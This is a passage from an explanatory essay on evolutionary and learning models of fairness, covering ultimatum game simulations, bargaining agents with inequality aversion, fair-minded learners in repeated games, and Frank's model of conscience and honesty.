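In a population of more than 20, a few refusers earn less than their rivals and die out. But if there are enough refusers at the start, proposers offer half and nothing selects against refusing. Huck and Oechssler also studied large populations whose members interact only within groups, which split when they reach a maximum size. If that size is below 2/ε and players rarely change type or group at random, the equal split almost always prevails in the long run. If the maximum size is larger, fair groups and entirely selfish groups can both last.

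The result depends on these proposers responding intelligently to the refusers around them. When Huck and Oechssler gave each player a fixed offer and a fixed rule for accepting, the low offer almost always prevailed. In a population where everyone offers half, a player who would accept less is at no disadvantage, because nobody makes a low offer. Such players can become common by chance, and players who make low offers then exploit them. Proposers who choose their own offers also start making low ones when refusers become scarce, but in a small population this immediately gives the remaining refusers an advantage again.

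### Reputation

Nowak and colleagues described how players who refuse low offers can gain more than a relative advantage. In their simplified game, players made either high or low offers, and either accepted or refused low ones. When players had no information about each other's pasts, the population always ended up making and accepting low offers, through the same drift that undermined the fixed strategies in Huck and Oechssler's model.

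They then supposed that proposers who normally made the high offer, *h*, might learn that a responder had accepted low ones, and that these proposers reduced their offers to that responder by *a* on average. Among these proposers, a refuser receives *h* and a player willing to accept less receives *h* − *a*. The refuser now also does better in the same-seat comparison, because a selfish player in its place would receive lower offers. This stops the drift, however small *a* is. A population that makes low offers can still sustain itself, but if random disturbances occasionally shift the mix of strategies, the fair population replaces it in the long run.

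A reputation for refusing low offers helps a responder only when some proposers are willing to offer more. If no proposer ever makes a high offer, the responder gets the same low offers as everyone else and loses the money each time they refuse one.

Akdeniz and van Veelen built a more general version, in which a proposer has a fixed probability of knowing the smallest offer the responder will accept. How proposers use this knowledge also evolves. Over most of the range, raising the probability raised both the responders' minimums and the offers. Even proposers who did not know a responder's minimum offered more, because responders with high minimums would still refuse low offers. When proposers always knew the minimum, responders set the terms, much as proposers do when they never know it.

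Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge that the probability of recognition should also evolve, since players with high minimums want proposers to know their minimums and players with low minimums want to hide theirs. They cite a 2018 experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which people predicted refusals from cues with some success, even without reputations. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) raise the further difficulty that proposers might avoid responders known to demand a lot. A responder known for refusing low offers would then get better offers but play fewer games.

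### Costly mistakes and noise

Other models don't involve reputation and rely instead on the proposer's mistakes costing more than the responder's. If a proposer offers €1 out of €10 to a responder who would have accepted €2, the responder loses €1 by refusing, while the proposer loses the €8 it would have kept by offering €2. Selection therefore removes offers that are too low faster than it removes refusals.

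Gale, Binmore and Samuelson applied this idea in 1995 to a very large population. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's presentation of the model, the share *x*ᵢ of proposers who offer *i* out of a sum of *n* changes at the rate

(1 − δ)(πᵢ − π̄)*x*ᵢ + δ(1/*n* − *x*ᵢ).

Here πᵢ is what those proposers earn, π̄ is the average for all proposers and δ is the rate at which players switch to strategies at random. The first term makes an offer more common if it earns more than average. The second pulls all offers towards being equally common. A similar equation governs the minimums that responders will accept. Because random switching keeps producing some responders with high minimums, proposers do better by offering more. Low offers then become rare, so responders lose little by having high minimums.

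*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) simulated populations of 100 players, each with its own offer and minimum acceptable offer. At each step, a newcomer replaced one player and copied another's strategy. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, but the researchers could weaken this link until the choice of whom to copy was almost random. Occasionally, the newcomer received a random strategy instead. With suitable settings, average offers fell between 30 and 50 per cent and average minimums between 20 and 35 per cent, as they do in experiments.

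They explain the minimums with the same spite calculation. When new strategies are rare, at most two are present at once. Suppose one player offers and demands 0.4 of the sum, and another offers and demands 0.3. The stricter player's offer is accepted, giving it 0.6 and its rival 0.4. It then refuses its rival's offer of 0.3, so neither earns more. Accepting would have left it with 0.9 and its rival with 1.1. A higher demand, up to one half, beats more possible rivals but by a smaller margin. When payoffs only slightly influence who leaves copies, these two effects balance at an offer and a demand of one third.

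When new strategies appear often, players meet every sort of opponent, and the players' absolute payoffs matter. The best strategy is then to offer half and accept any offer. When new strategies appear at an intermediate rate, the most common strategy is to offer more than one demands. For example, if the population size multiplied by the rate of new strategies is 2, the most common strategy is to offer 3/8 and demand 1/4.

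Rand and colleagues also asked 140 online workers to divide 40 cents. Those who found it less clear which people around them were successful offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions less accurate offered more but didn't demand more. Both results fit the model if the two survey answers measure how random success was and how changeable other people were where the workers learned to play, but that is a large assumption.

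### Biased mutations

Akdeniz and van Veelen found that the high offers and minimums in both noise models came mostly from how the models generated new strategies. Rand and colleagues drew each new offer and minimum uniformly between 0 and 1, so new values averaged 0.5 regardless of the old ones. Selection pushed the values towards 0, and the random replacements pulled them back up. Without selection, the averages would settle at 0.5. A researcher can therefore get any average between 0 and 0.5 by adjusting the strength of selection.

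To reduce this bias, Akdeniz and van Veelen let new strategies differ only slightly from old ones. In their version of the 2013 model, a new offer or minimum was within 0.1 of the old one, and was equally likely to be higher or lower except near the ends of the range. Average offers and minimums fell considerably. They made a similar change to the 1995 model, and it then took far more random switching to produce the same averages.

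Rand and colleagues had also tried small changes and reported qualitatively similar results. The two findings are compatible because some of the effect survives. Proposers in the revised model still leave a margin above the usual minimum, since they lose so much when refused. But the model reaches the averages seen in experiments only when selection is very weak, and the simulated populations then differ from human ones. Nearly everyone in a simulated population plays the same way at any one time, while the population wanders over almost every possible strategy. Human populations vary much more internally and much less from one another. Offers and minimums in the simulations also move almost independently, so the average offer is below the average minimum nearly half the time. In cross-cultural experiments, offers are related to what local responders will accept.

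Another mismatch remains whatever the settings. Players in the noise models, like selfish players who make mistakes, should most often have a minimum of zero, because they never gain by refusing. But when Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies that recorded responders' minimums, fewer minimums were below 25 per cent of the sum than between 25 and 50 per cent. They also pooled eleven studies in which responders answered an actual offer. Selfish responders who made random mistakes would accept an offer of nothing half the time, since either answer leaves them with nothing, and would accept any positive offer more than half the time. The estimated acceptance rate was below half both for an offer of nothing and for a range of low positive offers.

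In the 2023 version of their study, Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the data contradict every model in which refusing brings no advantage in reproduction or imitation. Explanations based on a recognizable commitment to refuse remain possible, though this result does not show that they are correct. In Huck and Oechssler's account, refusers do have an advantage if the population is small enough, so the main objection is still that the account requires such small groups.

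Akdeniz and van Veelen also doubt that people evolved an aversion to inequality in other games and simply carry it over to the ultimatum game. Most models of those other games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which altruism or perhaps spite evolves rather than an aversion to inequality. A dislike of unequal results also cannot by itself explain a 1995 experiment by Blount, in which refusals depended on whether a person or a computer had made the proposal.

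### Further models of noise and reputation

Ichinose and Sayama instead put the noise in the players' own decisions, so their simulated players' offers and minimum acceptable offers varied randomly from game to game. Proposers evolved to offer more, but responders' minimums hardly rose unless a refusal had a probability of roughly 0.8 or more of leading to another round with the same partner. A responder who refuses under those conditions is often just waiting for a better offer, as a selfish responder would.

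van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, raises different objections to the 1995 model. To produce fairly equal splits, it needs individual proposers and responders to learn at unreasonably different rates. The result also breaks down when random shocks affect a population of limited size. Like Akdeniz and van Veelen, he concludes that the explanation needs something more, and he turns to reputation.

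A responder can show that it refuses low offers only if somebody makes one. In a population where everyone offers half, refusers cannot reveal themselves, and a model that assumes proposers know about them hides this problem. Van Schoor therefore made the available information depend on how people were playing. He considered bad reputations, which reduce the offers a responder receives, and good reputations, which increase them. The two kinds reinforced each other and could lead to roughly equal splits. This is a plausible account of how such splits could arise in a society that began without them, which earlier reputation models had failed to explain.

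## Repeated bargaining between agents that learn

Two people who bargain repeatedly don't need reputations, because each can learn from what the other has done. Torsell (2026) simulated such pairs in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*. In nearly every version of the model, agents that disliked inequality earned more than selfish ones, whether their partner was selfish or fair.

The agents play a form of the Nash demand game, in which two players demand shares of a total at the same time and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. Here the total is 10, and each player can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. If the demands add up to less than 10, neither player gets the remainder. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to demand 5, or for one to demand 7.5 and the other 2.5.

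A fairness-valuing agent in this model loses utility in proportion to the gap between the two payoffs, whichever player is ahead, so its envy and guilt weights in the Fehr–Schmidt formula are equal. Torsell's main version sets both weights at 0.25. Getting 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 is then worth 2.5 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and getting 7.5 while the partner gets 2.5 is worth 6.25. These preferences leave the equilibria unchanged, so which type earns more depends on which equilibrium a pair reaches and how quickly.

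### Fictitious play

Each pair plays 50 rounds and learns by fictitious play, a standard model of learning in games. An agent treats its partner's demands as random draws with fixed but unknown probabilities. It keeps a weight for each of the three demands and estimates each demand's probability by dividing its weight by the total. The weights start as random numbers between 0 and 1, and after every round the agent adds 0.02 to the weight of the demand its partner just made. In each round, the agent makes the demand with the highest expected utility under these estimates.

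Suppose a selfish agent starts with weights of 0.20 for a demand of 2.5, 0.30 for 5 and 0.51 for 7.5. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.51/1.01, or 50.5 per cent, to its partner demanding 7.5. Demanding 2.5 always succeeds, so it is worth 2.5. Demanding 5 succeeds unless the partner demands 7.5, so it is worth 5 × 0.495, or about 2.48. Demanding 7.5 succeeds only if the partner demands 2.5, so it is worth about 1.49. The agent therefore demands 2.5. If its partner demands 5, the weight for 5 rises to 0.32 and the probability of a demand for 7.5 falls to 49.5 per cent. Demanding 5 is now worth about 2.52, so the agent demands 5 in the next round.

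A fairness-valuing agent with the same starting weights would demand 5 from the beginning. It values demanding 5 at about 2.35 and demanding 2.5 at only 1.68, because a demand of 2.5 will probably leave it with less than the other agent.

Neither type knows what its partner values, and both consider only the current round, so an agent cannot hold out for 5 to teach its partner to expect it. Both types follow causal decision theory and learn by the same rule, so neither earns more by modelling its partner better.

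### Why the fair agents earned more

Equal splits in all 50 rounds would give each player 250. Two selfish agents averaged 228 each, and two fair agents averaged 234. In mixed pairs, the fair agent averaged 236 and the selfish one 223.

The fair agent therefore did better by 13 in the head-to-head comparison. In the same-seat comparison, it earned 8 more than a selfish agent would have earned in its place when the partner was selfish, and 11 more when the partner was fair.

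Fair pairs did better than selfish pairs because they settled sooner, reaching an equilibrium in an average of 2.8 rounds, compared with 6.1 for selfish pairs. Before a pair settles, demands that add up to too much or too little waste some of the money. After it settles, no money is wasted, so the two players average 5 even if the division is unequal. The difference between 234 for fair pairs and 228 for selfish pairs comes almost entirely from the early rounds. Fair agents settle quickly because demanding 5 is their best choice under most beliefs about their partner, whereas a selfish agent's best choice changes more easily with its beliefs.

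In mixed pairs, the fair agent gained mainly by being slower to concede. Suppose an agent is sure that its partner will demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent concedes by demanding 2.5 as soon as it thinks 7.5 is more likely. A fair agent with a weight of 0.25 keeps demanding 5 until the probability of 7.5 exceeds about 71 per cent. About 90 per cent of mixed pairs ended with equal splits, but the fair agent took 7.5 in 7.2 per cent of mixed pairs, compared with 2.1 per cent for the selfish agent.

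The fair agent dislikes inequality, yet most of its lead of 13 comes from those unequal endings, which more often favour it. The extra 5.1 per cent of pairs, multiplied by a gap of 5 per round over roughly 45 remaining rounds, accounts for about 11.5. The fair agent's selfish partner earns 223, instead of the 228 it would average with another selfish agent. The fair agent itself earns 8 more than that average, about 5 from its partner's loss and 3 from reduced waste.

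### Stronger preferences and other demands

Torsell also tried stronger aversions to inequality. For comparison, two selfish agents always average 228 each.

| Inequality weight | Selfish agent with a fair partner | Fair agent with a selfish partner | Each of two fair agents | Mixed pairs ending in equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 223 | 236 | 234 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 226 | 239 | 241 | 94% |
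| 0.75 | 230 | 240 | 247 | 97% |
| 1 | 235 | 240 | 250 | 100% |

At a weight of 0.5, an agent that gets 2.5 while its partner gets 7.5 has a utility of zero, as a responder in the ultimatum game would with the same split. At this weight and above, no mixed pair ended with the selfish agent taking 7.5.

At weights of 0.75 and 1, the selfish partner also earned more than it would have with another selfish agent. The fair agent is so stubborn at these weights that its partner soon learns to demand 5, and both earn more. At a weight of 1, the fair agent demands 5 in every round, and two such agents waste none of the money. This weight is extreme by Fehr and Schmidt's standard, since their formula requires a guilt weight below 1.

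The size of the advantage also depends on the available demands. When players could demand 1, 5 or 9, two selfish agents averaged 179 each, while two fair agents with a weight of 0.25 averaged 205. In mixed pairs, the fair agent earned only slightly more than its selfish partner (194 to 192), but both earned more than agents in selfish pairs.

When the choices were 4, 5 and 6, the advantage almost disappeared. Two fair agents playing each other averaged 223 each, while agents in every other pairing averaged 222. This is probably because an agent gives up so little by conceding in this version that both types do it readily. If the partner will demand either 5 or 6, a selfish agent concedes when it puts the chance of 6 above 20 per cent, and a fair agent concedes when it puts that chance above about 26 per cent.

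Torsell's simulations use a single weight for envy and guilt, so they don't show how much each contributes. Envy makes an agent reluctant to accept 2.5 when its partner takes 7.5. Guilt makes it slightly less willing to demand 7.5, which should prevent some clashes. An agent with envy but no guilt might therefore do as well or better against a selfish partner, but the published results don't include one.

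### Spreading through a population

In the main version, a fair agent earns more than a selfish one with either type of partner. If higher-earning types always grow faster, fair agents will therefore take over a very large population from any starting share above zero. Torsell simulated 1,000 populations of 200 agents, each for 1,000 generations. Fair agents took over 990 of them, including 77 of the 87 that began with 20 or fewer fair agents. The other ten of those 87 became entirely selfish.

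Fair agents in the demand game raise their own earnings, so they can spread in a population of any size, whereas Huck and Oechssler's refusers could invade only small populations.

They also do so without their partners knowing their values. Torsell describes a 2023 model by Kim and Lee in which players made alternating offers without knowing the size of the total. In that model, aversion to inequality evolved only when players knew each other's types. In Torsell's model, 50 rounds with the same partner can make up for that missing knowledge, because a selfish agent only needs to learn that its partner keeps demanding 5, not why.

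Torsell warns against using the model to predict how common fair preferences should be. The populations contain only two types of agents and play only one kind of game, and disliking inequality might be a disadvantage in other games. Adding other types of agents could also change the result.

### Expecting fairness without valuing it

Under the model's rules, a selfish agent with the right expectations could earn just as much, although Torsell did not simulate this. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1 on its partner demanding 5 and no weight on the other demands. Fifty rounds can add at most 50 × 0.02 = 1 in total to the other weights, so the agent always considers 5 at least as likely as the other demands combined, and its best choice is always to demand 5. A fairness-valuing agent with an inequality weight of 1 also demands 5 every time, so the two would earn the same against any partner.

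O'Connor's caution about inferring psychology from behaviour also applies here, because the equal demands could come from a taste for equality or from a belief that people usually demand half. Either would help players choose among several equilibria, which is the role that fairness has in the 2018 LessWrong post.

This comparison depends heavily on the random starting beliefs. On average, Torsell's selfish agents begin by thinking that 7.5 is as likely a demand as 5. If almost everyone in a population splits equally, a selfish newcomer who has watched other people bargain should expect 5, and would lose little or nothing by being selfish. Values may still have an advantage over beliefs because evidence doesn't change them. If a partner kept demanding 7.5 for long enough, the selfish agent would concede, but an agent with an inequality weight above one half never would.

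Selfish learners don't always find the equal split as often as Torsell's do. About 82 per cent of those pairs reached it, but they had only three demands to choose from. Freeborn (2023), in *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games*, considers selfish players who must invent their demands. They occasionally try a random share and otherwise repeat old demands in proportion to the rewards these have brought. Fair outcomes are somewhat more likely than unfair ones, but players often settle on demands that are unequal and waste part of the total. If one player has learned to demand a lot, the other usually gets nothing by doing the same. As old demands become more established, the players experiment less and find it harder to move away from these outcomes.

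### Selfish agents that experiment

Selfish bargainers can also do better by seeking more information. In the simulations in *Rationality in context* (Klein, Marx and Scheller, 2020), partners can produce 4 units per round once they agree how to divide them. While both insist on 3, they produce nothing. Once one gives in, that agent gets 1 per round and its partner gets 3 for the rest of their time together. If both give in at once, each gets 2. Each pairing lasts 10 to 20 rounds, and then everyone gets a new partner.

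One type of agent always held out for the number of rounds that maximized its expected utility, given its beliefs about how long other people held out. Another type, the Experimenter, did the same nine times out of ten and never gave in the tenth time. Experimenters earned more in every setting Klein and colleagues tested.

They earned more because an agent that outlasts its partner learns exactly how long the partner was willing to hold out, while an agent that gives in first learns only that its partner would have lasted longer. The maximizers therefore collected biased evidence and underestimated how much they could earn by holding out. To confirm this, Klein and colleagues added a type that behaved like an Experimenter but learned nothing from the times it refused to give in. It earned significantly less than the real Experimenters.

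Klein and colleagues conclude that maximizing expected utility is an insufficient standard of rationality. Their simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because its maximizer considers only its earnings from the current partner. Holding out also causes an agent to gain information, so a selfish causal agent that cared about its later earnings would sometimes experiment to get it. Torsell's selfish agents are shortsighted too, so their losses to fair agents don't show that a more farsighted selfish agent would also lose.

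### Learning to cooperate with a selfish partner

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn whole strategies for repeated games. In each round, both players cooperate or defect. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. From time to time, a player compares its strategy with a slightly altered version and decides whether to switch.

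A selfish learner switches if this would raise its own payoff, given its partner's current strategy. A fair-minded learner has two aims. With probability ω, it switches if this would raise the sum of the two payoffs. Otherwise, it switches if this would narrow the gap between them. If the current gap is *d*, then

ω = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²),

where σ measures how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ at 0.1, it considers only the total when payoffs are equal. At a gap of 0.1, it looks at the total about 61 per cent of the time, and at a gap of 0.3 only about 1 per cent of the time.

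The main example is the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player can pay 1 to give its partner 2. Each gains 1 if both pay and nothing if neither does, but a player always saves 1 by not paying. About 94 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended up defecting. When a fair-minded learner replaced one learner in each pair, over 99 per cent of pairs reached the best joint outcome.

Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its payoff below its partner's. To narrow the gap, it then learns to cooperate more after its partner cooperates and less after its partner defects. Eventually, its strategy rewards cooperation enough that the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too. Payoffs become more equal, the fair-minded learner returns to raising the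 total, and the two move towards full cooperation.

The learner needs both of its aims, raising the total payoff and reducing inequality. McAvoy and colleagues found that learners who cared only about equality reached equal but often low payoffs, while selfish partners exploited those who cared only about the total. Learners who cared about equality and their own payoff, and so most resembled the fairness-valuing agents in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, did about as well as ordinary selfish learners. Disliking inequality is therefore not enough to produce the gain here. The successful learner also wants its partner to earn more, and its dislike of inequality protects it from exploitation.

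The experiments also included several other games. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if both cooperate, but a lone cooperator does worst. In a snowdrift game, each player prefers to do the opposite of the other, defecting if the other cooperates and cooperating if the other defects. In the hero game, both do better by choosing different acts, but they disagree about who should take the better role.

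| Game | Highest total: two selfish learners | Highest total: one selfish, one fair-minded | Equal payoffs: two selfish learners | Equal payoffs: one selfish, one fair-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt, two versions | 63% and 38% | 90% and 60% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Snowdrift, best if both cooperate | 25% | 98% | 27% | over 99% |
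| Snowdrift, best if players take turns | over 99% | over 99% | 22% | over 99% |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | 32% | over 99% |

The fair-minded learner was less successful in a Prisoner's Dilemma where taking turns to cooperate gave the lowest total payoff. It raised the share of pairs that reached the best outcome only from 3 to 20 per cent. One player can't raise the total by cooperating alone, so neither type of learner can escape once both players always defect.

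### Which learners take over

McAvoy and colleagues then had selfish and fair-minded learners compete in a large population. In the donation game, selfish learners took over if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies before their earnings counted. With somewhat more chances, the winner depended on which type was common at the start. With more than about 60 chances, fair-minded learners took over even if they began as only one player in a thousand. With enough time, they also took over in the other Prisoner's Dilemmas, in both stag hunts and in the snowdrift game where mutual cooperation was best.

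In every game studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its fair-minded partner. Selfish learners could still die out, because most of them met each other and did badly. A rare fair-minded learner earned more than another selfish learner would have in its place, whereas Huck and Oechssler's lone refuser earned less than a selfish agent would have.

Fair-minded learners had no such advantage in the hero game or in the snowdrift game where players do best by taking turns. Selfish learners already reached the highest total in both games, though they usually divided it unequally. A fair-minded learner made the division more equal without raising average earnings, and average earnings determine which type spreads.

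The comparison slightly favours the fair-minded learner, because the researchers usually chose the value of σ that earned it the most against a selfish partner in each game. They report similar but less good results with σ fixed at 0.25 across games. The selfish learner also judges each change against its partner's current strategy, ignoring how the partner might respond. McAvoy and colleagues mention learning methods that anticipate the partner's learning, but these need much more information about the partner. A selfish learner with this information might cooperate at first to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, and so obtain some of the same gains.

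Fair-mindedness can also reduce a player's earnings when the partner never learns. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. The program followed a fixed strategy that was either generous or designed to take most of the gains for itself, and participants always earned most by cooperating. Against the most exploitative program, a person who always cooperated would earn about 19 cents per round and the program about 37, but if the person always defected, both would earn about 10 cents. The 28 people who played against the most generous or the most exploitative program cooperated about 31 per cent of the time at first. By the end, cooperation had risen to 85 per cent with the generous program but was still only 33 per cent with the exploitative one. When participants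 knew beforehand that they were playing against a computer, this difference disappeared.

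## The Prisoner's Dilemma with players who care about fairness

Learners who meet the same partner many times can gradually make cooperation worthwhile for each other, but strangers who play a Prisoner's Dilemma only once cannot. In that case, a selfish causal agent defects whatever it expects the other player to do. A fairness-valuing agent may cooperate if it expects the other player to cooperate, because defecting would put it further ahead than it wants to be.

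Suppose the players face these payoffs in dollars, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### How much guilt cooperation requires

If an agent defects while the other player cooperates, it gets $5, which is $5 more than the other player, so its utility is 5 − 5β, where β is its guilt weight. If both cooperate, each gets $3, so its utility is 3. It therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 5β, or β > 0.4, and is indifferent if β is exactly 0.4. Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when both players have guilt weights of at least 0.4.

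Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever weights the players put on fairness. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets nothing and ends up $5 behind, so its utility is −5α, while defecting would give it a utility of 1. If one player is selfish and the other knows it, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because the selfish player always defects and the fair player therefore prefers to defect too.

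A fair agent's choice therefore depends on what it expects. If its envy and guilt weights are both 0.6, its utilities are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −3 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if *p* is 0.8 or more. This agent would cooperate with a known cooperator, but it defects if it thinks the other player is 75 per cent likely to cooperate.

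For other weights, as long as β is above 0.4, the agent cooperates if *p* is at least

(1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1).

More guilt lowers this threshold and more envy raises it. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the threshold is about 0.86 for an envy weight of 1 and about 0.95 for an envy weight of 4. The threshold is always above two thirds within Fehr and Schmidt's limits on the two weights.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt makes cooperation possible. Envy makes cooperation harder, because an envious player suffers more from being the only cooperator. In the ultimatum game, it was envy rather than guilt that earned the agent money.

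Fehr and Schmidt find the same obstacle in public good games, which extend the dilemma to larger groups. Each player decides how much to put into a common pool, and every dollar in the pool pays each member a fixed fraction of a dollar. Players get back less than a dollar for each dollar they contribute, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. Across the experiments they gathered, 73 per cent of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the last round. In their model, even people who care about equality stop contributing when they expect enough others to contribute nothing.

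Envy can help once players can punish each other. Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce each other's earnings, and about 80 per cent of players then contributed everything in the last round. Someone who strongly dislikes earning less than a free rider will pay to narrow the gap, so free riders have reason to fear punishment.

### Visible and hidden types

Two fair agents earn $3 each if they trust each other to cooperate. If they don't, they earn $1 each, the same as two selfish agents.

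Suppose 90 per cent of a population is fair, with both weights at 0.6, the rest is selfish, and agents meet at random. If everyone can see everyone else's type, fair agents cooperate with each other and defect on selfish ones, so a fair agent averages 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80. If nobody can see types, a fair agent that expects the other fair agents to cooperate puts the chance that its partner will cooperate at 0.9. This is above its threshold, so it cooperates with everyone and averages 0.9 × $3 = $2.70. A selfish agent then averages 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $1 = $4.60.

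| | Fair agent's average | Selfish agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see types | $2.80 | $1.00 |
| Nobody can see types | $2.70 | $4.60 |

Hiding the types lowers a fair agent's payoff by only 10 cents but raises a selfish agent's by $3.60. In the same-seat comparison, the fair agent earns $1.80 more than a selfish one when types are visible and $1.90 less when they are hidden. Cooperating is still the right choice by the fair agent's own values when types are hidden, because it has an expected utility of 2.4, compared with 1.9 for defecting.

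If the types spread according to what they earn, hidden selfish agents multiply until fair agents make up less than 80 per cent of the population. Fair agents then stop cooperating, and everyone earns $1. Because the two types now behave identically, selection between them stops.

Fehr and Schmidt's estimates put people well below that level. To match the offers people make in ultimatum games, they assume that 40 per cent of people have a guilt weight of 0.6 and that everyone else has a weight of 0.25 or zero. Even with a partner who was certain to cooperate, only that 40 per cent would cooperate, which is too few to meet anyone's threshold. The formula therefore predicts that everyone defects in a single dilemma between strangers who choose simultaneously.

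### Guilt as a credible promise

The prediction changes if the second mover sees the first mover's choice before making its own. Suppose the second mover has a guilt weight of 0.6. If the first mover cooperates, the second gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the first mover defects, the second does too. A selfish first mover who knows this will cooperate, because it earns $3 by cooperating and $1 by defecting.

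A selfish second mover would have answered cooperation with defection to get $5. A first mover who knew this would have defected, and both would have earned $1. The fair second mover earns $3 instead. Any guilt weight above 0.4 is enough to make it return cooperation, and its envy doesn't matter because it never has to earn less than the first mover.

A selfish second mover would also like to promise to return cooperation, but the first mover would have no reason to believe the promise. Guilt makes it credible, much as envy makes a responder's threat to refuse credible in the ultimatum game. The envious responder got more money but no more utility, because its envy cancelled the gain, whereas the guilty second mover gets $3 and a utility of 3, because both players earn the same amount. Its gain also does not come at the expense of the first mover, whose earnings rise from $1 to $3 as well,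 bringing the total from $2 to $6.

This advantage depends on the first mover knowing whom it faces. If a selfish first mover knows only that a share *q* of second movers is fair, it earns 3*q* on average by cooperating, so it cooperates if *q* is above one third. With Fehr and Schmidt's estimate of 40 per cent, it would expect $1.20 from cooperating with a stranger, so it would cooperate. A selfish second mover would then earn $5 and a fair one $3. The selfish second mover earns more because selfish second movers are not common enough to deter first movers from cooperating.

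A fair first mover needs a higher *q* than a selfish one to cooperate. With both weights at 0.6, it gets a utility of −3 if the second mover exploits it, so it cooperates only if *q* is at least two thirds. If 40 per cent of second movers are fair, a selfish first mover cooperates but a fair one defects.

Experiments support the general prediction that moving in turn encourages cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt cite studies by Watabe and colleagues in 1996 and Hayashi and colleagues in 1998, in which first movers cooperated far more often than players who chose simultaneously, and second movers very often returned cooperation. This doesn't show that second movers disliked inequality, because a wish to repay kindness could also have led them to cooperate. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of this kind of motive, people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to hurt those who don't.

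### Frank's model of a conscience

The economist Robert Frank's theory centres on the visibility of such feelings. In many ventures, people do well only if they can commit to doing something that will later seem unattractive. *Virtue is a grace* (Ridley, 1996) retells one of Frank's examples, in which two friends think of opening a restaurant. The cook could exaggerate the cost of the food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If both friends cared only about money, they would expect to be cheated and might never open the restaurant. But if each knows that the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can go ahead.

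Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, notes that a blush may embarrass someone by exposing a lie, but that being known to blush is a great advantage where trust matters. In his model, honest people don't cheat a partner even when nobody could punish them, while dishonest people always cheat when they can't be punished. In the terms used above, an honest person behaves like an agent whose guilt outweighs the extra money from defecting.

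Honesty shows only imperfectly. Each person has some observable feature, such as posture, perspiration or a facial expression, which varies at random around one level for honest people and another for dishonest people. The two ranges overlap, so what an observer sees is evidence rather than proof. If a share *h* of people is honest, and a certain expression is *r* times as common among honest people as among dishonest ones, then someone with that expression is honest with probability

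*hr* / (*hr* + 1 − *h*).

If half the population is honest and the expression is four times as common among honest people, the probability is 0.8. That would be just enough for the agent with envy and guilt weights of 0.6. If only 40 per cent were honest, the expression would have to be six times as common among honest people to reach 0.8.

Frank also assumes that honest people must pay to recognize each other. A simplified version with the payoffs above shows how this cost can keep both types in a population. Suppose an honest player can spend $0.60 to find out who is honest and then deal only with honest partners. The player earns 3 − 0.6 = $2.40 if it checks and 3*h* if it doesn't, so checking is worthwhile only if *h* is below 0.8.

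When more than 80 per cent of people are honest, nobody bothers to check. Dishonest people exploit honest ones, earn more than $4 each and become more common. When fewer than 80 per cent are honest, honest people check. Dishonest people can then deal only with each other and earn $1, while honest people earn $2.40 and become more common. The population therefore tends back towards 80 per cent honest. If checking cost $1.20, it would tend towards 60 per cent. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank gives the extreme case of defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads, who would die out because recognizing them would cost nothing.

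In this model, an honest player with a conscience earns about $2.40 when the mix of honest and dishonest players is near equilibrium, compared with the $1 everyone would earn if no one were honest. But honest players have no permanent advantage over dishonest ones, because selection favors dishonest players whenever honest ones become too common.

Ridley gives a cynic's reply to Frank, that this kind of honesty is really an investment. An honest person occasionally loses by not cheating but gains more over time by being trustworthy. This may explain why a conscience evolved, but someone who is honest only for their own benefit would cheat whenever cheating benefited them more, so they could not credibly make the promise that brings the reward.

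### Cheats who look honest

Mimicry is a more serious problem for the model. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, points out that two ways of behaving and two kinds of appearance should allow four types of people, but Frank's model includes only cooperators who look honest and defectors who look dishonest. If a defector who looked honest entered the population, others would cooperate with it and it would defect. Such defectors would spread and eventually eliminate cooperation.

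Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. The arrangement breaks down if a mutant grows the beard but doesn't help. Critics have argued that Frank's explanation relies on the same mechanism and is equally unstable.

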